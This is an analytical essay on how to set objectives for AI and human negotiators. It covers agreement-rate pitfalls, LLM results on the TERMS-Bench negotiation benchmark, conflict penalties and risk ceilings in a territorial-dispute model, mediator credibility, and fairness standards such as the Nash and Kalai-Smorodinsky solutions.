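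The same result follows from counting only what each deal adds to the no-deal value. With a no-deal value of 0.3, the selective agent gains 0.5 from each deal and the accommodating agent gains 0.25. The accommodating agent closes more deals, but not enough to make up for gaining half as much from each. A principal with a good alternative should therefore care less about the agreement rate, even if the negotiator is the same.

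Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, use the identity with failure worth zero and call the trade-off it describes the acceptance dilemma. They took bidding programs from the 2010 negotiation competition, replaced the programs' rules for accepting offers, and tested each replacement in 2,520 negotiations. The opponents could not accept anything, so the rule being tested decided whether there was a deal. The simplest rule accepted any offer worth at least a fixed amount.

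| Accept any offer worth at least | Agreement rate | Payoff per deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.842 | 0.501 |
| 0.90 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |

Programs with a threshold of 0.20 always reached a deal but scored lower on average than those with a threshold of 0.80, which failed to reach one 40% of the time. The best fixed threshold was 0.55. If failure had been worth 0.3, most of its advantage over 0.80 would have disappeared, with scores of 0.643 and 0.621 respectively. If failure had been worth more than about 0.37, the 0.80 threshold would have done better.

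A negotiator can also improve its terms without losing deals. One of Baarslag and colleagues' better rules accepted an offer if it was at least as good as the one the program was about to make. In the last 2% of the negotiating time, it also accepted any offer that matched the best of the opponent's recent ones. Programs with this rule reached agreement practically every time and scored 0.762 on average. Programs that accepted any offer once 95% of the time had passed also always agreed, but scored only 0.648. Programs that accepted almost anything from the start agreed about as often and scored 0.492, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish the three groups.

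### When people accept deals worse than no deal

People sometimes agree when they should walk away, even without an instruction to agree. In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (2014), Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson had people negotiate a property sale in which the parties' interests were so far apart that both would do best to leave without a deal. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely to walk away than people negotiating alone. In a second experiment, a teammate helped most on the side with the greater need to judge whether the parties' interests were compatible.

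An earlier account of the research, *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010), tests two explanations. One is faulty judgement, which would explain why the side with more information to process benefited most from having a second person. The other is that people want to be liked. Individuals seemed more agreeable than teams, and agreeable behaviour was associated with a higher chance of agreement.

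The word "agreement" may be part of what attracts people to a deal. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues offered people two options, one of which was worse for them. Calling the worse option "Agreement" instead of "Option A" led more people to choose it, and calling the better one "Impasse" instead of "Option B" put more people off it. When participants bargained face to face, many of them accepted deals worse than their best alternative.

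A human negotiator who treats agreement as the only goal is making a mistake, and a colleague may catch it. A designer who rewards software only for reaching agreement deliberately builds the same mistake into every negotiation. Walmart's chatbot avoids the worst effects because managers define the acceptable trade-offs beforehand. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, chatbots of this kind give predictable results, unlike AI tools whose output varies from one run to the next.

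Research exercises may also make agreement look like a better objective than it is. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words suggesting agreement but only 232 suggesting failure. In one popular exercise, the two sides share $18 million if they agree, but if they fail, the seller loses six months and the buyer loses $12.5 million, so almost any deal is a good one. If developers train or test their software mainly on such exercises, it will get little practice at recognising when to leave without a deal.

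### What TERMS-Bench measures

Some of the newest tests therefore include negotiations that ought to fail. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which a language model haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. Fixed rules determine the simulated party's decisions, which a second language model puts into words but cannot change. Since the researchers know the simulated party's lowest or highest acceptable price, they can calculate how much of the bargaining range the tested model captured.

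The researchers tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. In a third of these, the two sides' limits did not overlap, so no deal could be good for both. There were six types of simulated party, including a candid one whose messages gave useful hints and an aggressive one that applied pressure. Besides the agreement rate, the researchers measured the share of the bargaining range each model won, how often it agreed when it should have walked away, and how often it broke the rules. They also asked each model to estimate the other side's limit, urgency and attitude, and compared its estimates with the true values.

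For comparison, the researchers added simple programs that conceded, with every offer, a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their own limit. The table covers negotiations in which a mutually beneficial deal was possible. The overall share counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share of the range per deal | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
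| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Program conceding 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

The agreement rate identifies GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, as a poor negotiator, but it is much less useful for comparing the others. Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but won about a quarter less overall. GLM-5.1 had the second-lowest agreement rate of the 13 models but the second-highest overall share. The program that conceded 30% each time, without reading anything the other side wrote, matched the best agreement rate of any model.

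The models rarely fell into the agreement trap. Each faced 600 negotiations that it should have left without a deal. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed about once. But this test was easier than the property sale, where Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson's participants had to work out whether the two sides' interests were compatible. Each model's instructions stated its limit as a number, and the simulated party never accepted a price beyond its own limit, so a model could make a bad deal only by ignoring the number it had been given.

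Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder, commercial version of the task, in which a merchant has to consider resale value, the cost of fulfilling the order and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. Claude Opus 4.6 and the best of the simple programs walked away equally often, so comparing their agreement rates would not show that Claude made 41% more profit ($68,592 compared with $48,776).

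Small mistakes also add up. When the researchers linked the negotiations into a series with running costs, the five strongest models stayed solvent in every session and finished with between $380 and $443. Grok 4.20 had closed 99.1% of the possible deals in the main test, but it went bankrupt in one of four sessions and finished with $110 on average. Four sessions are too few to estimate a bankruptcy rate reliably, but they show that a model with a high agreement rate can still run out of money.

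Knowing more about the other side did not reliably help either. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses about its opponents but won only a middling share of the range. All 13 models did worse when the simulated party's messages contained useful hints than when they were neutral, though for four of them the difference was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much. If so, an instruction to secure agreement could lead a model to concede even more.

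TERMS-Bench provides little evidence about the argument from relationships. The simulated party has no future business to withdraw and cannot resent a hard bargain, so a model that wins 70% of the range faces no later consequences. Doubao's more generous terms might benefit a company that will need the same supplier next year. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same two parties from one contract to the next.

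### When agreement is a good proxy

An agreement objective works well when every contract the negotiator may sign is better than no deal and none is much better than another. Suppose each permitted contract is worth between $600 and $800 more to the buyer than no deal. A negotiator that closes as many contracts as possible gains the buyer at least $600 from each. A perfect payoff maximiser could not close more contracts or gain more than $800 from each, so the agreement objective costs the buyer at most $200 per negotiation. That may be less than the cost of working out the payoffs properly.

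Someone has to keep those limits up to date. If a rival supplier cuts its price, the buyer's no-deal value rises, and contracts that were acceptable last month may now be worse than walking away. A signed contract is also of little use if the supplier cannot fulfil it, so MIT Sloan Management Review recommends approving suppliers before automated negotiations begin.

The territory example does not comfortably meet any of these conditions. With a minimum of 0.4, the demands B might accept are worth between 0 and 0.5 more to A than war. The same calculation therefore guarantees only that A loses no more than half the territory by pursuing the agreement objective. Raising the minimum to 0.5 cuts the actual loss to 0.056, but A can safely choose 0.5 only because it already knows B will always accept half.

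## The case for avoiding conflict

In the territory example, securing agreement and avoiding conflict are effectively the same goal. They differ in most commercial talks, where failing to agree usually harms nobody, so a negotiator that aims only to avoid conflict has no reason to sign a bad contract. It has to make concessions only when failing to agree would cause harm.

Much of the harm from war is permanent, because no later decision can bring back the people it killed. Two states that settle on a poor division can reopen talks the next year, and a state that keeps the peace today can usually still fight later. But settlements can be hard to reverse too, as the Finns feared when they refused Stalin's demand for islands.

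The people who suffer most in a war also tend to have no part in the bargaining. One argument for a negotiator that represents only its principal was that the other side can speak for itself and refuse a deal. Families living near the border in either state can't do this, and neither can the refugees who would flee to State C or the soldiers of a leader who benefits from war without suffering its harm.

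Estimates of a war's cost are also least reliable for the worst wars. Governments have seen many border clashes but no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Suppose that one war in a hundred spreads out of control and costs A ten times what the territory is worth. That possibility raises A's average cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2. But a record of 50 earlier wars has about a 60% chance of containing no such disaster, and a negotiator that learned from a record without one would still estimate the cost at 0.1.

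Some extra caution protects A against this kind of mistake while giving up little. Demanding 0.6 instead of 0.65 lowers A's average payoff by only about 0.006 if its estimate is right, and raises it by about 0.019 if A's true loss from war is 0.3. A defender of payoff maximisation could reply that A should correct its estimate of that loss and go on maximising, which is good advice when A knows how large the correction should be. When disasters are rare, A probably doesn't know this.

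### A penalty for conflict

Let k now stand for the conflict penalty. A war lowers the negotiator's score by k, in addition to the 0.1 that A loses by fighting. As before, d is the amount by which A's demand exceeds half, and B fights with probability 2.5d.

Negotiator's score = (1 − 2.5d)(0.5 + d) + 2.5d × (0.4 − k) = 0.5 + (0.75 − 2.5k)d − 2.5d²

The score is highest when d = 0.15 − 0.5k, so the best demand is 0.65 − 0.5k. A's expected payoff in the table excludes the penalty because the penalty affects only the negotiator's score.

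| Penalty k | Best demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |

Each step down the table reduces risk by 12.5 percentage points, but A gives up more each time. A gives up about 0.006 in the first step, 0.019 in the second and 0.031 in the third.

A can slightly reduce the risk of war with little loss of expected payoff because its payoff curve is flat at the top. If A's demand falls short of 0.65 by an amount e, the chance of war falls by 2.5e while A's expected payoff falls by only 2.5e². Doubling e doubles the reduction in risk but quadruples the loss of payoff. Something similar happens whenever the payoff varies smoothly around the best demand.

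With a penalty of k = 0.1, the negotiator keeps lowering its demand until preventing one more war would leave A worse off by a tenth of the territory. The designer can therefore set k by estimating the harm a war would do to people whose losses A's payoff leaves out. If the only such harm were State C's loss of 0.1, the right penalty would be 0.1.

An excessive penalty does little damage in this example, because B always accepts half, so the negotiator never needs to demand less. Other disputes have no such lower limit. In the earlier variant in which only B knew A's chance of winning, a penalty of 0.4 would make A's negotiator demand 0.3 of the territory, less than the 0.4 A expects from fighting.

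### A ceiling on the probability of conflict

A government that can't quantify how bad a war would be may find it easier to say how much risk of war it will tolerate. The negotiator then chooses the demand that maximises A's expected payoff while keeping the chance of war within that limit. With a limit of 10%, d can be at most 0.04, so A demands 0.54 and expects a payoff of 0.526.

A penalty of 0.22 would produce the same demand, but the two objectives can lead to different demands when circumstances change. Suppose B's cost of fighting could be anything up to 0.8 instead of 0.4, so that B is more likely to give way. The negotiator with the penalty now demands 0.74 and accepts a 30% chance of war, because it has more to gain from a high demand. The one with the ceiling demands 0.58 and keeps the risk at 10%. A's expected payoff is 0.638 with the penalty and 0.562 with the ceiling. The penalty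 suits a designer who thinks that enough territory could justify a greater risk of war; otherwise, the ceiling is the better choice.

A negotiator with a 10% ceiling on the risk of war has no reason to go below 10%, even when it could do so by giving up very little. A ceiling on each dispute also does not limit the total risk. A state that runs a 10% risk in ten separate disputes has a 65% chance of fighting at least one war. The negotiator can also exceed the ceiling by underestimating the risk. If B's cost never in fact exceeds 0.2, a demand of 0.54 carries a 20% chance of war, twice the ceiling.

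### A ban on certain actions

The third option is to forbid particular actions, such as striking first or issuing an ultimatum. The negotiator can obey without estimating risk, and an inspector can check its compliance from a record of its actions. Telling a language model to consider de-escalation is much vaguer, because it doesn't specify which acts are forbidden or how much is worth giving up for peace.

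However, a ban on striking first would change nothing in the territory example, because only B decides whether to fight. A's negotiator could obey the ban and still demand 0.65. To lower the risk of war, the ban would have to limit A's demand. A rule against demanding more than 0.54 has the same effect as the 10% ceiling, but only while B's likely costs stay the same.

A first-strike ban could help more when each side might attack out of fear that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If B believed A would never strike first, B would have one less reason to strike first itself. But Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell has argued that rational adversaries cannot fall into this kind of spiral. If Powell is right, the ban would help only against opponents prone to panic.

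A rule that depends on who attacks first also rewards a state for provoking its rival. Fearon cites historians who think that in July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was anxious for Germany not to look like the aggressor. One of them, Luigi Albertini, concludes that on 27 July the chancellor was trying to persuade Britain that any war would be Russia's fault. An automated negotiator forbidden only from striking first could learn to bargain the same way.

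### The deterrence objection

All these figures are calculated as if B accepts and refuses the same offers whatever A's objective is, but if B knew about the penalty, it might hold out for more. They also start from an existing dispute, so they don't address the deterrence objection that a state with a reputation for avoiding conflict will face more disputes, and perhaps more wars.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows how this can happen. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that Argentina would presumably not have started the crisis if it had known that Britain would fight. Argentina's mistaken belief that Britain would not fight led to a war that neither government would have chosen over the status quo.

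A greater willingness to fight can reduce the chance of war. Suppose B is considering seizing a border strip from A. B gains 0.2 if A lets the strip go and loses 0.1 if A resists. If A resists with probability r, B expects to gain 0.2(1 − r) − 0.1r = 0.2 − 0.3r, so it seizes the strip only if r is below two-thirds. When A is 70% likely to resist, B leaves the strip alone and there is no war. If a conflict penalty lowers that probability to 50%, B seizes the strip and war follows half the time. A could also avoid war by never resisting, but it would lose the strip and perhaps more territory later.

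The objection's strength depends on how the designer writes the objective. It applies most strongly to a ceiling on the risk of war. Once B has seized the strip, resisting means certain war, so a negotiator limited to a 10% risk would have to give way. A penalty on every war has a similar but weaker effect. A ban on striking first does little harm to deterrence because A can still hit back, but it doesn't prevent the wars that A's own demands cause.

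The designer could instead apply the penalty only when war follows a new demand by A, and not when A resists an attack. A would then ask for less without making it easier for others to take what it already has. This distinction is harder to apply to a real dispute, in which both states may sincerely believe that the territory was theirs to begin with. Even so, the deterrence objection gives A a reason to resist attacks, but not a reason to demand 0.65 rather than 0.6.

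### Why a peace-seeking mediator may not be believed

Kydd argues that aiming to avoid war can make a mediator useless at one of its main tasks, which is to warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. Avoiding war might seem the obvious objective for a mediator because it has no territory to lose.

In Kydd's model, the mediator has independent but imperfect information about how much one party minds fighting. It can pass this on to the other party, which then makes an offer. The model is similar enough to the territory example to use the same numbers. Suppose the mediator has intelligence, correct 80% of the time, on whether B's cost of fighting is above or below 0.2. If A trusts the mediator, A's best demand is 0.7 after hearing that B's cost is high and 0.575 after hearing that it is low.

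| Mediator's intelligence | What it tells A | A's demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's cost is high | The truth | 0.700 | 20% |
| B's cost is high | That B's cost is low | 0.575 | 7.5% |
| B's cost is low | The truth | 0.575 | 30% |
| B's cost is low | That B's cost is high | 0.700 | 80% |

A mediator that wants only peace will always say that B's cost is low and B is ready to fight, whatever the intelligence shows, because war is less likely if A believes the warning. A can work out that the mediator would say this regardless, so it ignores the warning and demands 0.65, and the chance of war is 37.5% again. The mediator's preference for peace therefore makes war more likely. If A could rely on the mediator, the chance would average 25%, and A's expected payoff would rise from 0.556 to 0.581.

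The mediator cannot solve the problem by asking B how resolved it is, because B has as much reason to bluff to a trusted mediator as to A.

Kydd's solution is a mediator that is partly on the side of the party it advises. If the mediator also wants A to get more territory, it has a reason to tell A when B is likely to back down, so A can believe it when it says B is likely to fight. With the numbers above, a mediator that loses 0.1 from a war, as A does, needs to care about A's share only 14% as much as A does to tell the truth. A mediator that loses more from a war would need a stronger bias.

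During the Falklands crisis, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. Kydd contrasts this with the war over Kosovo in 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with the Serbian leader and the threat of invasion did not matter.

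Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when they were allied to the mediator. This is what we would expect if friendly mediators were better at persuading them to make concessions, but many of those mediators were great powers that may have relied on rewards and threats instead of information. Suitable mediators may also be rare, because a government that knows one side's intentions well often sympathises with that side. Haig's long association with British officials put him in a good position to judge whether Britain would fight, but it also made the Argentines discount what he said.

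Mediators may also be credible for reasons other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democratic mediators have more to lose by deceiving the parties, because a free press is more likely to expose them.

The same difficulty could arise inside A's own government. Kydd concedes that his mediator may look more like an adviser. If A's negotiator has a large conflict penalty and also reports on B's intentions, it has an incentive to exaggerate B's readiness to fight, and officials who know about the penalty have reason to discount its warnings. A might do better to get its assessments of B from a system without the penalty.

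### A mediator that commits to a rule

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) offers a partial reply. Its mediator also wants only to minimise the chance of war, but it commits to a rule for its recommendations before hearing from either side. Each side privately reports whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then proposes a division, which either side may refuse, or it quits and they fight.

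Suppose war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1. A strong side would take the remaining 0.8 from a weak one, while two equally matched sides would expect 0.4 each. Each side is strong with probability 2/3 and knows only its own strength. A strong side expects about 0.53 from war, so without further information it would refuse an even split. For these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following rule.

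| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes half each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.8 for the strong side five times in six, and half each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes half each one time in four, and quits otherwise |

The mediator quits when both sides claim to be strong, to discourage bluffing. If it always proposed an even split in that case, a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong. Under the quitting rule, a weak side expects one-third of the prize whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to lie.

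The mediator occasionally proposes an even split between unequal sides to hide information. When a strong side is offered half, it can't tell whether its opponent is weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is one in four, so fighting would bring the strong side 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average. That equals the mediator's proposal, so the strong side does no worse by accepting.

War then occurs in a third of disputes. If the two sides had to announce their strength directly to each other, war would have to occur in at least 40% of disputes for both to tell the truth. Hörner and colleagues also prove that their mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. The mediator's advantage over direct talks depends on the secrets being about strength. They point out that Fey and Ramsay found no such advantage when the secrets were about the cost of war, as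 in the territory example.

The reply is only partial because this mediator has no information of its own to pass on, and Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may be useful when a mediator does. Kydd doubts that a mediator could keep a promise to let a war happen when it knew enough to prevent one. Hörner and colleagues say that mediators and disputants often recognise the value of being willing to quit, but agree that a mediator that cannot commit itself may do no better than direct talks. Software could make the commitment easier to believe, because both sides could inspect its rule for quitting beforehand and the program would follow that rule, provided that its operator could not intervene.

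*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a version of this mediator on people dividing a resource. A computer applied the best rule, which the participants knew in advance. Participants were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, but they reached peace no more often than those who communicated directly.

Part of the explanation is that the rule leaves little room for error. In the numerical example, a strong side is barely willing to accept half. If even one weak side in twenty claims to be strong, a proposal of half becomes slightly more likely to mean a weak opponent, and the strong side does better by fighting. Casella and colleagues found that participants' departures from the theory reduced their individual payoffs only slightly but led to substantially more conflict.

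## The case for fairness and joint benefit

A negotiator that aims only for agreement, or only for peace, still needs another standard for choosing the terms of a deal. If that standard isn't A's payoff, fairness is the obvious candidate.

A fair offer is also easier to defend for B's government, which has to justify any settlement to its parliament and its army. The government can say "both countries gain equally from avoiding a war" instead of "this was the most they could get out of us". Officials who can justify the terms may be more willing to sign them, and slower to try to get out of the agreement when their army grows stronger.

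Aiming for joint benefit can also make the gains larger. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines that Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. If they swapped only Bill's book for Jack's knife, Bill would gain 4 by his own valuation and Jack would gain 2 by his. In the deal Nash recommends, Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. A negotiator that considered only the swap of book for knife would miss most of these gains.

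### Sums, products and equal shares

The simplest measure of joint benefit is the sum of the two payoffs. It ignores how the total is divided and what each side would get without a deal. Bill and Jack can gain at most 18 in total, and several trades achieve this. One gives Bill 14 and Jack 4, while another gives Bill 20 and leaves Jack 2 worse off than he would be with no deal. A negotiator that maximises the sum therefore needs a separate rule against deals that leave either side worse off than no deal.

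Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on EU goods. The EU's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Every tariff gives a total of 1. But if someone measures the EU's payoff in units half as large, it becomes 2(1 − t), and the total becomes 2 − t, which is highest when the tariff is zero. The EU would make the same choices in either unit, so no one can tell from those choices which unit is right.

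The Nash solution avoids this problem by multiplying. It first subtracts each side's no-deal value from its payoff to find its gain, then picks the deal with the largest product:

(A's payoff − A's no-deal value) × (B's payoff − B's no-deal value)

Doubling the EU's payoffs doubles this product for every tariff, so the best tariff stays at one half.

Nash derived the rule from four requirements. No other deal should be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions should gain the same amount. Changing the units of one side's payoffs should not change the deal. And if the parties would choose a deal from a list, removing other deals from the list should not change their choice. He proved that only his rule satisfies all four when the parties can draw lots between deals. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's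 preferences.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of requirements, without the one about shorter lists. An example shows what is wrong with that requirement. Suppose a supplier and a retailer can each gain 75, or either can gain 100 while the other gains nothing. They can also draw lots between these deals. The Nash solution is 75 each. A new deal then becomes available that gives the supplier 100 and the retailer 70. For any given gain to the supplier, the retailer can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution switches to the new deal, and the retailer's gain falls from 75 to 70.

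The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain, meaning the most it could gain without pushing the other below its no-deal value. In the example, both sides could gain up to 100, so they gain equally. They can gain about 77 each on average by drawing lots between the new deal and the one that gives the retailer 100. Under this solution, the retailer benefits from the improvement in its options.

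### A poor no-deal value

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both measure each side's gains from what it would get without a deal, so a side that would suffer badly from failure tends to get worse terms, though how much worse depends on the solution used. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied Nash's theory to a problem of fair division, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*. Luke plays the piano and his neighbour Matthew plays the trumpet. Each can hear the other, and they must decide who plays on which evenings.

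In a standard version of the example, Luke gets 7 from playing alone, 4 from listening to Matthew and 1 if they both play at once. Matthew gets 10 from playing alone, 3 from listening to Luke and 2 if they both play at once. Without a deal, both play every evening.

| Standard | Luke's share of the evenings | Luke's gain | Matthew's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0% | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Nash | 7% | 3.2 | 7.5 |
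| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 36% | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Equal gains | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Luke hates the noise of both instruments together so much that he would get half of his best possible gain from never playing and just listening to Matthew. The Nash solution therefore lets him play one evening in fourteen, a figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* also gives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is better for him because it gives each musician 68% of his best possible gain. Equalising the gains would let him play half the evenings, but, like maximising their sum, it requires a common unit for the two men's enjoyment.

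One evening in fourteen is hard to call fair. Kıbrıs points out that a bargaining rule can be either a prediction of what negotiators will do or advice like an arbitrator's, and that Nash meant his as a prediction. Nash did write of "fair bargains", but his requirement that negotiators in identical positions gain equally expressed an assumption that they were equally skilled at bargaining, and equal skill is no reason to think that the result is just.

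Attitudes to risk raise the same doubt. If the country joining the EU dislikes gambles, so that its payoff is √t instead of t, the Nash tariff falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff falls to 0.38. A bolder opponent might well force such a country to accept less, but disliking gambles doesn't make the country deserve less. An objective built on either rule will produce terms that partly reflect this bargaining weakness but are labelled fair.

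### Dividing the gain from peace

Suppose both states know that B's cost of fighting is 0.2. War is then worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B, so peace gives them an extra 0.3 to divide. If A gets a share x of the territory, the product of their gains is (x − 0.4)(0.7 − x), which is largest at x = 0.55. B then gets 0.45, and each state does 0.15 better than in a war. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same, because the most either side could gain is 0.3.

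If B's cost of fighting is c, an equal split of the gain gives A a share of 0.45 + c/2. A would get 0.45 if B lost nothing by fighting and 0.65 if B's cost were 0.4, so each extra 0.1 of damage that B would suffer in a war gives A another 0.05 of the territory. If B's cost is high because its cities lie close to the border, B's government could reasonably ask why that entitles A to more land.

When B's cost is hidden, a negotiator might assume it is the average, which is also 0.2, and demand 0.55. B fights if its cost is below 0.05, so war still follows 12.5% of the time, a third as often as with a payoff maximiser.

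| A's demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 | 0.453 | 0.984 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 | 0.378 | 0.934 |

Demanding 0.55 instead of the payoff maximiser's 0.65 lowers A's expected payoff by 0.025 and raises B's by 0.075. But the offer is fair only to a B with average costs, and wars happen when B's costs are lowest, which is when the offer is least fair to B. For example, if war would cost B 0.02, B expects 0.48 from fighting, and a negotiator with that information would have had to demand 0.46 to split the gain equally.

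A negotiator that maximises the sum of payoffs never demands more than half when B's cost is hidden, because any risk of war lowers the expected total.

### When both negotiators are fair

Suppose that, as in the earlier case, both states know that B's cost is 0.2, but each state's negotiator is now instructed to be fair. A's negotiator treats an equal gain from peace as fair, so it claims 0.55. B's treats an equal division of the land as fair, so it claims 0.5. Together the claims come to 1.05, which exceeds the whole territory by 0.05. If neither negotiator gives way, the two states fight over that 0.05 and lose 0.3 between them.

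Neither of Fearon's main explanations for war applies, since neither state has private information and any settlement would hold. Two payoff maximisers would each accept the other's proposal if the only alternative were war, because A would get 0.5 instead of 0.4 and B would get 0.45 instead of 0.3. The fair negotiators fight because each refuses terms it considers unjust. They would have agreed if war had cost both states the same, because equal gains over war and an equal division would then both have given A half.

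*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with programs that learned to play simple games. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between options B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects B, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff selects S. The Nash solution is for both players to follow the same coin toss between B and S, which gives one an average of 3 and the other 1.5.

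In another game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. They can pick up some coins only by arriving together. Collecting coins together every time produces the largest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also pick up coins of its own colour alone, and a standard that penalises inequality would let the disadvantaged player take those coins from time to time.

Stastny and colleagues trained programs separately, as two companies might, and then paired them. One of their training methods produces a program that cooperates according to a chosen standard and punishes a partner that appears to cheat. Programs that had never met usually cooperated in two comparison games that have only one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they had the same standard and much worse when their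 standards differed.

In the coin game with unequal benefits, two programs that each maximised the sum of their payoffs scored 0.82 together. On this scale, 0 means cooperation has failed and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the standards. When one of them played with a program that penalised inequality, the score was 0.12. This was partly because a program could treat its partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punish it.

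The proposed remedy is to give each program a list of standards it can accept. If the partner behaves unexpectedly, the program first checks whether the partner is following another standard on the list. If so, the program picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed standards. When the sum maximiser played with a program that could accept either standard, the score was 0.69 instead of 0.12. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common.

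In the territory example, a negotiator for A that recognised both standards would let B have half. A would get 0.05 less than under its preferred standard, but 0.1 more than from war. But Stastny and colleagues found that a program open to both standards ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on, and they argue that no design can escape this trade-off completely.

Their programs also had advantages that negotiators rarely have. Each knew the other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers had chosen the standards on the lists. The fair-minded agents on Zhou's road nearly always agreed, but both had been given the same instruction. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principle to use. A language model can at least attempt this, though A's negotiator would have an obvious reason to argue for equal gains, and B's for equal land.

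### Caring about the other side without giving in

Psychologists have studied whether human negotiators who care about the other side reach better deals. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined the results of 28 studies that compared prosocial negotiators, who care about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic ones, who care only about their own. It also took account of resistance to yielding, which is a negotiator's unwillingness to make concessions.

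They tested two theories. Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition implies that a prosocial motive (concern for the other side) should help in general, while Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory implies that it should help only negotiators who also hold firm on their own goals. The evidence supported dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown.

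The example of Bill and Jack shows why this might be. If both are kind and easily satisfied, they swap the book for the knife and stop there. If both are kind but each is determined to do well, they keep looking for trades that help one without hurting the other, and they find those involving the pen and the toy. Telling a negotiator to "be fair and accommodating" could therefore produce worse deals for both sides than telling it to meet its principal's goals while helping the other side meet its own.

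The size of the advantage is less certain. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon found that results varied with how studies treated pairs that failed to agree. Firm negotiators may fail to agree more often, so a study that left out those pairs could make firmness look safer than it is. Results also varied with whether participants were doing a class exercise or had volunteered.

A negotiator's prosocial motive can come from incentives as well as character. In Beersma and De Dreu's *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, students negotiated a joint venture in groups of three. Some had incentives based on their own results and others on the team's. Those with team incentives found more integrative agreements, which make use of the parties' different priorities. This is encouraging for a designer who can change a program's reward, although rewarding the team's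 result is easier inside one company than between two hostile states.

Threats may also undermine cooperation. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert expected that giving cooperative negotiators more power to punish each other would reduce trust and make them share less about their preferences and priorities. States in a territorial dispute can punish each other severely, so the meta-analysis may overstate how useful a prosocial objective would be in a crisis.

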